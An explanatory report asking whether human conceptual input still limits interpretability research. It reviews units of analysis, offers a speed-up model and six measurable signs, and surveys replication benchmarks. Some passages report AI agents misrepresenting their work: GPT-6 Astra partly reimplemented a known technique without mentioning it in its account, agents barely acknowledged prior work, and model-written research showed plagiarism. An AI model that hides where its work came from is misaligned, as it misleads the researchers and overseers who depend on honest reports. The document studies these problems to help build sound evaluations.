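# Signs that human conceptual input is ceasing to be the bottleneck in interpretability research

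## Units of analysis in interpretability and who has supplied them

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Developers don't write the procedure a network follows. They design a training process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the network produces good outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work back from those numbers to the procedure. To do this, they must first divide the network into parts, and it is far from obvious what the parts are. The kind of part they choose is the unit of analysis. A research programme's ontology is the whole set of units and relations that it takes a network to consist of.

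Humans have proposed nearly all the units of analysis now in use. Research agents, which are tool-using language models that plan, run and interpret experiments over many steps, now run many of the experiments, so it matters whether they can supply the units too. "Conceptual input" means choosing questions, units and standards of explanation, as distinct from running and analysing experiments. Conceptual input is the field's bottleneck if adding more of it would speed up research more than adding computing power, experimental labour or anything else.

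### From neurons to features and circuits

A network passes its input through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron adds up weighted signals from the previous layer and outputs one number, its activation. Researchers treat a layer's list of activations as a point in "activation space". Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate these layers with attention heads, which move information between positions in the text.

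The neuron was the obvious first unit of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) connects the early studies of single neurons with the "neuron doctrine" of Cajal and Sherrington, which holds that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Zeiler and Fergus found edge detectors in the first layers of an image classifier in 2014, and a year later Karpathy's group found some neurons that tracked quotation marks or brackets in networks that read text, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers did this early work by hand and judged success informally, by whether a person could name what made the neuron fire.

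Many neurons don't work as units of analysis because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets as separate things, so the neuron isn't detecting some subtle likeness between cats and cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 different connections and can't be interpreted.

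Olah and colleagues proposed two replacements, features and circuits. A feature is a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons) that represents one concept. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as the circuit that detects cars from windows above and wheels below. The researchers called these claims speculative, and proposed judging claims about circuits by whether they are falsifiable, meaning that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. They gave seven lines of evidence for a family of curve detectors. For the last, they set all the weights by hand and got a detector that behaved much like the original.

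Other researchers applied circuits to language models, often using whole attention heads as the parts, but with less success. Heads are also polysemantic, according to Sharkey and colleagues. A well-known 2022 circuit for identifying which person in a sentence is the indirect object contains more than two dozen heads and leaves out the neuron layers.

### Two neurons, five concepts

*Zoom In* also offered a probable explanation for why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, and in the next layer the car signal is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, in which features share neurons so that a network can represent more features than it has neurons.

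Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. One took in five numbers, each standing for the strength of one concept, squeezed them through two neurons and tried to reproduce all five at the output, where a last step set negative values to zero. When the concepts were present most of the time, training kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was rare enough, training found room for all five. A little arithmetic on an idealised version shows how. Let the five concepts point in directions 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon, and produce these activations at full strength:

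| Concept present | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| 3 | −0.97 | 0.71 |
| 4 | −0.97 | −0.71 |
| 5 | 0.37 | −1.14 |

Each of the five concepts can be read back from the two neurons by multiplying the current activations by that concept's row, adding the two products, subtracting 0.45 and setting any negative result to zero. When only concept 1 is present, its reading is 1.20 × 1.20 − 0.45, or about 1. The reading for concept 2 is 1.20 × 0.37 − 0.45, which is just below zero and so becomes zero. The other three readings also become zero.

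The drawback of this arrangement is that concepts can interfere with each other. If concepts 1 and 3 occur together, the activations add up to 0.23 and 0.71, the readings for both concepts fall to zero, and concept 2, which is absent, gets a reading of 0.44. But if each concept occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, a concept that is present is accompanied by another only about 4% of the time, so the arrangement is worth the occasional error. The first neuron has a positive activation for concepts 1, 2 and 5, so the five directions, which each represent one concept, are easier to interpret than the neurons.

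Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are directions, someone has to find them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

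**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

Here each **d** is a direction, each f measures how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total size of the f's, so that most of them are zero for any given input. The team studied a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, one of which fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from 8 billion activation vectors, and closely studied the one with 4,096 features.

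Bricken and colleagues first tried to build networks free of superposition, but gave up the approach partly because of a simple argument. In it, a single neuron can only be on or off, and four equally common contexts each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires for one context alone, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training for prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Experiments confirmed this, as individual neurons were still polysemantic in models trained so that only one could be active at a time. Other researchers have continued to train sparse networks in the hope of more readable parts.

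The SAE itself was less of an invention. Cunningham's group arrived at it independently in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), building on earlier work by Sharkey and others. The mathematics goes back to Olshausen and Field's sparse coding in the 1990s, which grew out of the study of vision. People recognized that this old method fitted a new problem. Bricken and colleagues judged the result by whether a person can say when a feature is active, whether its effects later in the network agree with that description, and whether the features together account for much of what the layer does. They looked for a single number to summarize these criteria but found none satisfactory.

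### Attribution graphs and parameter components

Sharkey and colleagues list several problems with SAEs. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features, its performance dropped to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Larger SAEs split broad features into many narrow ones, and in the limit would give every input its own feature. The features also depend on the data used to train the SAE. Finally, an SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how the network computes it.

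Attribution graphs address the last complaint. They are built with transcoders, which are related to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., Anthropic, 2025) replaced the neuron layers of an 18-layer language model with a "cross-layer" transcoder and traced the steps from prompt to answer. According to the documentation of the software package *circuit-tracer*, the resulting graph contains the direct effect of every active feature and every input token on every other feature and on the output. It also has error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Researchers test the graph by forcing a feature to a new value and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This is a good test, but the graph describes the substitute network rather than the original, and Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can give the same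 output by different means.

The other response was to decompose the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) proposed the parameter component, a vector with one entry for each of the network's parameters. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered across several layers, one direction in parameter space should hold that fact, and deleting it should change nothing on inputs that do not use the fact. The components must add up to the original parameters (faithfulness), as few as possible should be needed for any one input (minimality), and each should involve as little computational machinery as possible (simplicity). Their method for finding these components recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the same aims but used a different procedure.

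Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the approach to a small language model with 67 million parameters. They also made the standard stricter, requiring that the parts an input does not use be removable in any combination, including combinations an adversary picks to do damage. About 10,000 subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix, were in use, and on average 205 of them mattered at any position in the text. The team then varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, and counted only those active at least once in a million tokens (words or pieces of words). This count, which is not comparable with the earlier 10,000, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all of their dictionary at every size. Many of the subcomponents in attention layers also spanned several heads,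 which suggests that the head was the wrong unit.

The evidence for the new units is mixed. They gave a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders under the usual training objectives, but this advantage disappeared when the objectives matched. The decomposition was only moderately robust to an adversary allowed 20 search steps, and it failed completely against one allowed 160.

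Rather few people have supplied these units. Olah co-wrote *Zoom In*, *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Sharkey worked on early SAEs and co-wrote the first and the latest of these papers on parameter components.

### Four levels of proposal

Asking whether an agent can supply concepts is too coarse, because proposals differ in how much of the existing ontology they take for granted. The scale below is specific to this report, and the field has no agreed equivalent.

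1. Describing a given component. An example is the finding by Bushnaq and colleagues that one subcomponent is active on forms of the verb "to be". Software already writes such labels in bulk, though theirs missed that two subcomponents track position in the text and not meaning.
2. Naming a mechanism built from known units. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two pathways that inhibit each other and then merge, and they named the pattern "unioning over cases".
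3. Proposing a new kind of unit, such as the SAE feature or the parameter component.
4. Proposing a standard for judging units, such as falsifiability in 2020, or faithfulness, minimality and simplicity in 2025.

It is hard to judge a finding's level from how surprising it is. *Zoom In* reports neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, which nobody had expected, but this is still a level 1 description of a neuron. Levels 3 and 4 are also hard to distinguish in practice. Braun and colleagues, for example, more or less defined their unit as whatever meets their standard.

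### What automation does to a badly chosen unit

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: decompose the network, describe the parts, and test the descriptions. Agents can do the describing and testing almost without limit, but both steps assume the network has already been decomposed. An agent studying the first neuron in the pentagon example would correctly report that it is active for concepts 1, 2 and 5, and other agents could replicate the finding. Thousands of such reports on different neurons could all be true without any of them mentioning the five directions.

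With SAE features, it is harder to see when the units themselves are wrong. Barez and colleagues note that often fewer than half the features recur when researchers retrain the same SAE from a different random start. An agent could correctly label all 131,072 features of a large dictionary and still find most of them missing from the next one. When a description fails a test, either the description or the decomposition may be wrong, and an agent allowed to revise only descriptions will keep doing so even when the decomposition is at fault.

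An explanation that passes every test may still need revision. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found both explanations incomplete and proposed a broader one that incorporated them.

How to decompose a network properly thus remains an open question. Sharkey and colleagues say that "feature" still lacks a satisfactory formal definition, that superposition may be true or merely useful, and that existing theories of why networks generalise have not yet given interpretability usable units. In a November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still ask whether researchers should expect one correct description of a mechanism or several. By then, some researchers were again defending even the neuron as a unit of analysis.

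*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, concedes that no criterion for a good explanation is watertight but denies that this is the bottleneck. It argues that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest available metrics, so methods can improve a lot before the definitions matter. If that is right, agents could search for better units using a metric that people have already written down, and they might be able to do level 3 work fairly soon. But the post also expects each metric to turn out to be flawed and need replacing, and writing the replacement is level 4 work.

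## What observations would show that human concepts no longer limit progress

One way to find out whether human concepts limit research is to supply one more of them and see how much the results improve. Researchers can give some agents a human seed, which is a research idea written by a person, and let other agents start without one. Both groups get the same amount of computing power, C. The value of the human concept is the difference between their average scores:

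value = E[score | human seed, C] − E[score | no seed, C]

E stands for the average over many runs. If the value stays near zero even for the best ideas people can offer, human concepts have stopped limiting progress on that task. If it is clearly positive, human concepts still help, but they are the bottleneck only if nothing else would help more.

Compute has to be equal because an agent without a seed may reach the same place by trying more things. A seed's value can therefore also be stated as the amount of compute it saves. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures skill at designing experiments in this way. A model that matches a human expert's score with half the experimental compute has twice the expert's "taste". The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3 on this scale. People chose the eight research problems, so the test leaves out much of conceptual input, but its results show that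 the choice of scale matters a lot. The leading models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured in compute saved, but only every 14.6 months when measured by final score, with no recent change in the latter trend. A human seed could likewise save a lot of compute without changing the final score, so a good experiment would report both.

The definition covers only the value of one more human concept. Agents have already learned a vast number of these concepts in training, and another might not help them even if they could do little without the ones they have.

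### Why faster experiments tighten the bottleneck

Suppose an interpretability project takes 100 days, with people spending 20 on conceptual work and 80 on running and analysing experiments. Agents then take over the experiments, but the conceptual work still takes people 20 days.

| Speed of experiments | Conceptual work | Experiments | Total | Speed-up | Conceptual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
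| Original | 20 days | 80 days | 100 days | 1 | 20% |
| 10 times faster | 20 days | 8 days | 28 days | 3.6 | 71% |
| 100 times faster | 20 days | 0.8 days | 20.8 days | 4.8 | 96% |
| Instant | 20 days | 0 days | 20 days | 5 | 100% |

If h is the original conceptual share and experiments become k times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k), which is Amdahl's law. However large k becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1/h, which here is 5.

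At the start, halving the conceptual work would save 10% of the project's time, and halving the experimental work would save 40%. Once agents run the experiments ten times faster, halving the conceptual work would save 36% of the remaining time, and halving the experimental work would save 14%. So automating experiments at first makes human concepts a tighter bottleneck. A laboratory whose researchers spend most of their day deciding what to study may simply have automated everything else, and its agents may be no worse at concepts than a year earlier.

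*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) builds a more general model on the same law. In this model, a task consists of many small decisions, and some fraction of them are novel, meaning the agent's existing knowledge doesn't cover them. Human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the task or stays constant, with nothing in between. If interpretability works like that, human concepts would remain about as important as ever until rather suddenly they no longer mattered.

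Real research doesn't follow either model exactly. Projects can overlap. A person who starts the next project while agents finish the current one completes a project every 20 days, so output reaches the five-fold ceiling even though each project still takes 28 days. Adding more agents also helps less than one might hope. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams doing the same work produce little more than one, and that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Copies of one model also share its biases. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Similarly, a thousand copies of one agent might all propose variations on the sparse autoencoder.

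Fast trial and error weakens the model more seriously, because it can replace some of the conceptual work. If agents can test so many candidate units that a person needs only 5 days of conceptual work instead of 20, and the extra trials add 4 days, the project takes 17 days, a speed-up of 5.9. This exceeds the ceiling, although a person still supplied the concept. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes a real case of search replacing judgement. Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it overnight, and the agent found improvements he had missed. He thinks researchers should take themselves out of the loop wherever an objective metric exists, and expects worse results in "softer" areas. Interpretability includes both kinds of problem. An agent can test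 whether a unit predicts the effect of an intervention, but it has no agreed metric for whether a different way of dividing the network would be better.

### Six signs

The levels in this table are those of the four-step scale, from describing a component (1) to proposing a standard for judging units (4).

| Sign | What to measure | Result that would count | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human seeds stop helping | Scores with and without a human idea, at equal compute | A difference near zero, with a small margin of error, for strong ideas | Same as the seed's |
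| 2. A model reaches a withheld concept | Results on the original problem from a model that never saw the concept | A solution as good as the human one | 3 for a unit, 4 for a standard |
| 3. An agent's unit beats human units | Accuracy of predictions on unseen tasks, at equal compute | A lead that recurs on other networks | 3 |
| 4. Agents abandon an assigned unit unprompted and prove right | How often they reject good units and bad ones | Many more rejections of bad units, and replacements that predict better | 3, or 4 if they also replace the test |
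| 5. Other teams adopt an agent's unit | Use by unconnected teams, plus records of the unit's origin | Continued use where human units are available | 3 |
| 6. Overall speed-up passes the ceiling | Time per finished result, and conceptual hours before and after automation | A speed-up above 1/h at equal quality, with people's hours falling | Any; the speed-up doesn't reveal which |

Each of these could appear while human concepts still limit progress.

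### Seeds that make no difference

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran something close to the seed experiment, but in alignment training rather than interpretability. Their agents developed training methods to reduce faults such as sycophancy and deception in small language models. The agents started from a human idea in thirty runs and chose their own direction in thirty others, working on the same faults and models. The two groups of runs scored about the same.

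Chen and colleagues say that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help. Both groups read the same survey of published research before they began, and they relied on it heavily. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one existing approach. The experiment therefore measures how much one more human idea helps agents that already have the literature. An interpretability agent that has read *Towards Monosemanticity* will probably try a sparse autoencoder whether or not anyone suggests it.

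Several other features of the design reduce the difference between the two groups. Chen and colleagues told the seeded agents to give the human idea a fair try, then drop it if something else clearly worked better. That is sensible for finding good methods, but it weakens the human idea's influence. The ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger researchers might have done better. People also chose the benchmarks, so even with a perfect null result, level 4 would still depend on humans.

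An experiment can also easily produce a null result because it is too small. With 30 independent runs in each group, the 95% interval around the difference extends about half a standard deviation in both directions, so the experiment would often miss a seed that improved results by a third of a standard deviation. Two extra groups would make the result easier to interpret. One would start from an irrelevant idea, and if it did as well as the others, the agents were probably ignoring their seeds. The other would work without access to the relevant literature, though the researchers could not remove what the model had already learned from it in training.

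### Concepts the model should not know

The withheld-concept test addresses that last problem by using a concept published after the model's training data end. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a training technique that improved on a strong baseline. Both models' results fell well short of those of SDPO, a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen.

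Results from newer models show how the test can mislead. By the time Owen and Bye finished their write-up, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Someone who read only the score and Astra's account would have concluded that the model had invented something comparable to SDPO.

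Checking for this sort of memory is hard. As a simple screen, *IdeaScientist* (2026) gave five models the titles of ten recent papers and asked what the papers contained. It found no reliable recall, but warns that this does not prove the models were unaware of every paper in the evaluation. *InquiTree* (2026) compares scores on papers from before and after a model's cutoff. A large drop on the later papers suggests that the model relied partly on memory for the earlier ones. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) goes furthest, with a model trained only on historical text. Its developers checked for leaks by asking the model about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about anything after the cutoff means that later text got into the training data.

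An interpretability version of the 1913 model would be trained only on text from before 2020, then tested on whether it could arrive at superposition or sparse autoencoders. Its training data could fairly include the sparse coding work of the 1990s, because the human inventors had that too. But the models able to do research are recent, and their training data includes nearly everything the test would withhold. In practice this leaves only concepts published in the months after a capable model's cutoff, and each new model shortens the list. Shadow evaluations avoid the problem by using unpublished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the results.

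Even a clean test supplies some conceptual input when it states the problem, though how much is hard to say. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), agents had to come up with both the problem and the method from the earlier literature. Their best idea for each paper matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem and 12% of those about the method. These figures suggest that the method is harder to recover, so a test that states the problem would still leave the harder part to the agent. The grading should also give credit for a different concept that works as well as the human one, or it will reward imitation.

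### Units that agents propose

If an agent proposes a new unit, researchers can compare it with SAE features and parameter components by how well each predicts results on tasks that played no part in designing any of them. One such task is predicting the results of interventions, which *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* recommends as a training objective for interpretability assistants. Each unit has to get the same compute and comparable training, or any lead may be as fragile as that of parameter components over transcoders.

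Luck is the easiest problem to fix. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues produced roughly 150 scored methods for each fault, and the headline figure is the best score among them. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Retesting the top method on new tasks removes this advantage.

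A unit can also score well on a test while carrying no information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics. Physicists often want a simplified description of a system, with variables that predict their own future. A description that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, since zero always follows zero, and it passed the test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on all 129 when a second test checked whether the description preserved anything about the original system. Similar problems arise in interpretability. For example, researchers value units that recur when they repeat the training, but a unit with the same value on every input would recur every time.

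The same study found a subtler gap in SAE features. The researchers selected features that fired much more often than chance on a particular word or word-piece, then removed each feature's contribution and checked whether the model got specifically worse at predicting that token. It did for 45% of the features they could evaluate, against 0.5% of control features. The first test was informative, since the controls almost never had the effect, but more than half the evaluated features that passed it got no support from the second, perhaps partly because the second test has limited sensitivity. Researchers should apply both kinds of test to an agent's unit and to the human units it competes with.

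A win on these terms may still involve no new concept. The company Prime Intellect had agents compete, without internet access, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Two Claude models did much better than the others, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones. An agent can earn a high score at level 2 by skilfully recombining known techniques, so someone has to look inside the winning unit to tell whether it belongs at level 3.

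Agents that abandon a unit they were told to use would be showing a different ability, noticing that the decomposition is wrong. Researchers would need to count wrong rejections as well as right ones, because an agent that rejects 40% of all the units it receives will sometimes be right. They could give some agents a network in which each neuron stands for one concept and others a network like the pentagon example, where five concepts share two neurons, and ask all of them to explain the neurons. Rejecting neurons 5% of the time in the first network and 80% of the time in the second would be evidence of judgement, while equal rates would only show a habit of rejecting them.

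The pentagon itself is too famous for this, because an agent might recognise it. Similarly, an agent that gives up on SAE features may be repeating objections that Sharkey and colleagues published. The agent must also act unprompted. Some of the agents that Chen and colleagues ran switched to another training method when it scored better, but both methods came from the literature, and people designed the score that the agents used to decide when to switch.

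When other teams adopt a unit, people with no stake in it judge it on networks its inventor never saw. But the account of where the unit came from could still be wrong. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), experts told to look for plagiarism examined 50 research documents written by language models and found it in 24%. The automated detectors that the researchers tried were inadequate. Owen and Bye report that their agents barely acknowledged earlier work in their write-ups, even when the models' reasoning showed where the method came from. So the record needs to include the reasoning, the prompts and the rejected proposals as well as the final paper.

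The rejected proposals matter because if agents propose a thousand units and a researcher picks out the one worth having, the researcher's judgement may be the scarce input. One could check this by having another agent choose from the same thousand and seeing whether its choice does as well. Joint work is even harder to assess. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring directions, the scientists often asked it what to investigate, but when developing a specific question, they usually brought the question or idea themselves. A unit that came out of such an exchange would have no single origin to document.

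### Speed past the ceiling

An overall speed-up above 1/h seems like the most direct evidence, but using it requires knowing h, the share of research time that conceptual work took before automation. A six-fold speed-up would exceed the ceiling of 5 if h was 20%, but not the ceiling of 10 if h was 10%. Few laboratories will have a good figure for h, because researchers have ideas while debugging and few of them record that time as conceptual work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend tracking how researchers allocate their time, and suggest that outside groups develop time-tracking software. They also propose randomised trials that compare people and AI, which would at least avoid relying on impressions of how much time AI saves.

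Even with a good figure for h, the speed-up could come from easier questions, lower standards, or trial and error that reduces thinking time but still requires some. So the hours people spend on conceptual work also have to fall, preferably to almost zero.

The sign can also fail to appear even when human concepts have stopped limiting progress, because something else may be holding it back. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Forethought asked five AI researchers to imagine an AI company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. Their answers suggested that compute for experiments would be a likely bottleneck. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that some bottlenecks go unnoticed until earlier ones disappear. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, warns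 that new measurements of automation may not resolve experts' disagreements, because their assumptions about how AI research works differ so much.

### Which signs are hardest to produce by accident

Adoption of an agent's unit, with a full record of its origin, is probably the hardest of these observations to get by accident, because many unconnected teams would have to make the same mistake and keep making it. A win on unseen tasks ranks second, since repetition can rule out luck and a second kind of test can rule out an empty result. The unprompted and correct rejection of an assigned unit ranks third, and it needs a control group to mean much. Reaching a withheld concept ranks fourth, because a single leaked paper can produce it. A speed-up past the ceiling ranks fifth, because a poor guess at h can produce it. Seeds that make no difference rank last, because noise, weak ideas or agents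 that ignore the seeds will all give that result.

Roughly, the signs that can appear soonest are also the easiest to produce by accident. A seed experiment takes weeks, while adoption may take years and would confirm the change well after it had happened. Adoption would also miss any unit that agents find useful but people can't understand. Several signs together don't necessarily make a strong case, because they may share a flaw. For example, memorised literature could produce a null result for seeds, success on a withheld concept and a well-argued rejection of SAEs.

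### Output counts and novelty scores

Much of what people cite as evidence of automated research measures volume. Paper counts can rise through level 1 work alone. The share of code that AI writes, which Chan and colleagues cite as 50% of new code at Google, has the same limitation. Writing code falls mostly within the 80 days of experiments in the example above, so if AI wrote all of it, the conceptual share would only rise. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that tokens per researcher more than doubled at OpenAI with GPT-5.6, but this mostly indicates how much people use the model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI report metrics such as productivity, resource use and the pace of experiments, none of which measures whether staff understand the work.

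Novelty scores seem more relevant because they are supposed to measure ideas, but language models rarely score an idea as unoriginal. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), several leading models judged research ideas against related work, and none correctly identified any idea in the lowest novelty category. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel when human experts did not, and often missed that the questions were narrow or stayed close to their source. The scores are also unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) compared six judges and found that small changes to the prompt swung their accuracy, more so when the ideas came from a model.

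Agents can also raise their novelty scores when required to. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could pursue a method only if a model judge found it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

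## What replication and engineering benchmarks can and cannot show

Most tests of research agents aren't designed to detect any of the six signs. In a replication benchmark, an agent tries to reproduce published results, and in an engineering benchmark, it tries to get the highest score it can on a task someone else has set. Both mainly measure how well agents carry out research. This is still relevant to the bottleneck, because if agents can run almost any experiment a person can describe, something other than running experiments must be holding interpretability back.

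### How PaperBench works

The best-known replication benchmark is OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. An agent gets one paper, a list of clarifications from its authors, a computer with a GPU, and internet access. It has to write all the code from scratch, without looking at the original code, and provide a script that runs every experiment. Starace and colleagues then run the script on a clean machine to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

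PaperBench scores an agent's replication of a paper with a rubric, a tree of requirements that was written with one of the paper's authors and that the agent never sees. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, each covering whether the code implements part of the method correctly, whether that part ran, or whether a result matches the paper. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and each branch of the tree gets the weighted average of the marks below it. Suppose a simple rubric gives the method a weight of 3 and the results a weight of 2. An agent that implements two-thirds of the method but matches no results scores (3 × ⅔ + 2 × 0) / 5, or 40%.

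The first scores, from spring 2025, are now out of date. In the main test, which gave agents 12 hours per paper, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and averaged 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, which rose to 24.4% when the researchers stopped it from finishing early. Nearly all of this credit came from writing code. In those higher-scoring runs, o1 scored 43.3% on the code requirements, 4.5% on running the code and zero on matching the paper's results.

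For a human baseline, eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three attempts at each. On three of these papers, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The model led at first, but its score barely moved after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day. The comparison favours people a little, since they could use AI assistants and only the best attempt counted. Even so, they scored only 8.9% on matching results. Starace and colleagues don't expect even the original code to get full marks, because it is often incomplete or contains bugs, so a score of 100% would take exceptional execution.

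### An interpretability paper in the test

One of the 20 papers is mechanistic interpretability research. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues study how direct preference optimisation, a training method, makes a language model less toxic. They trace toxic text to particular vectors in the model's neuron layers and find that training leaves those vectors largely intact but shifts the model's activations away from them.

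An agent replicating this work starts with the whole paper, so it already has the question, the unit (the vectors), the method for finding them, the tests and the conclusion. The rubric has 96 requirements: 36 for code, 44 for running it and 16 for results. None gives credit for the idea of looking for such vectors. In the better set of runs, o1 averaged 30.3% on this paper, somewhat above its overall average, though the three runs ranged from 19.7% to 44.0%. These scores don't suggest that interpretability research is especially hard to execute, but three runs on one paper aren't much evidence.

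The selection of papers also kept most level 4 work out of the benchmark. Starace and colleagues excluded position papers and pure theory, where researchers often argue for new standards. They included only papers detailed enough to replicate from the text, so the text already contained any concept an agent needed.

### Benchmarks that leave the method open

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, gives agents more freedom. Starace and colleagues describe it as seven open-ended tasks in machine learning research engineering, most of which give the agent a scoring function that measures exactly how good its current solution is. The agent has no paper to follow and can use any approach. Wijk and colleagues also had human experts attempt the tasks. Agents were ahead early on, but people were ahead when both had more time, a pattern that later appeared in PaperBench.

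The evaluation organisation METR later used RE-Bench in its original calculation of time horizons, the length of task that models complete half the time. Models soon became too capable for those tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of them took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones.

*AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a newer benchmark from Berkeley that is closer to a test of ideas. It starts from 48 published computer science papers and their code. The designers delete the code that implements each paper's main contribution and leave everything it depends on in place. An agent then has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that beats the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 papers, and GPT-6 Astra on 22.

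These results are impressive, and the agent starts without at least some of the human idea. But it can infer a lot about what belongs in the gap from the gap's position and the surrounding code, and it may remember the paper from training. A pass could therefore come from invention, memory or careful tuning of a familiar technique.

### Is execution still scarce?

Current results vary a lot between tests. LLM Stats' *PaperBench*, an online leaderboard, lists Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 at 63.5%, about three times the best score in the original main test. The leaderboard doesn't specify whether this is the full benchmark or Code-Dev, a cheaper version that skips running the code. This matters because o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev but 24.4% on the full test. Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, and The Decoder reports that the model reproduced a research paper in testing and improved on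 the results.

Agents do much worse at complete replications across the sciences. The company UniPat AI built PaperBenchX from 93 research papers, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fully replicated only 13.98% of them, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (2026). This figure isn't comparable to PaperBench's average score, which gives partial credit. The article also notes that matching a paper's number doesn't prove success, because the number could come from the wrong physical model or a simulation that stopped too early. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses workflows from scientists' own research, the best model solved 30% of 70 tasks.

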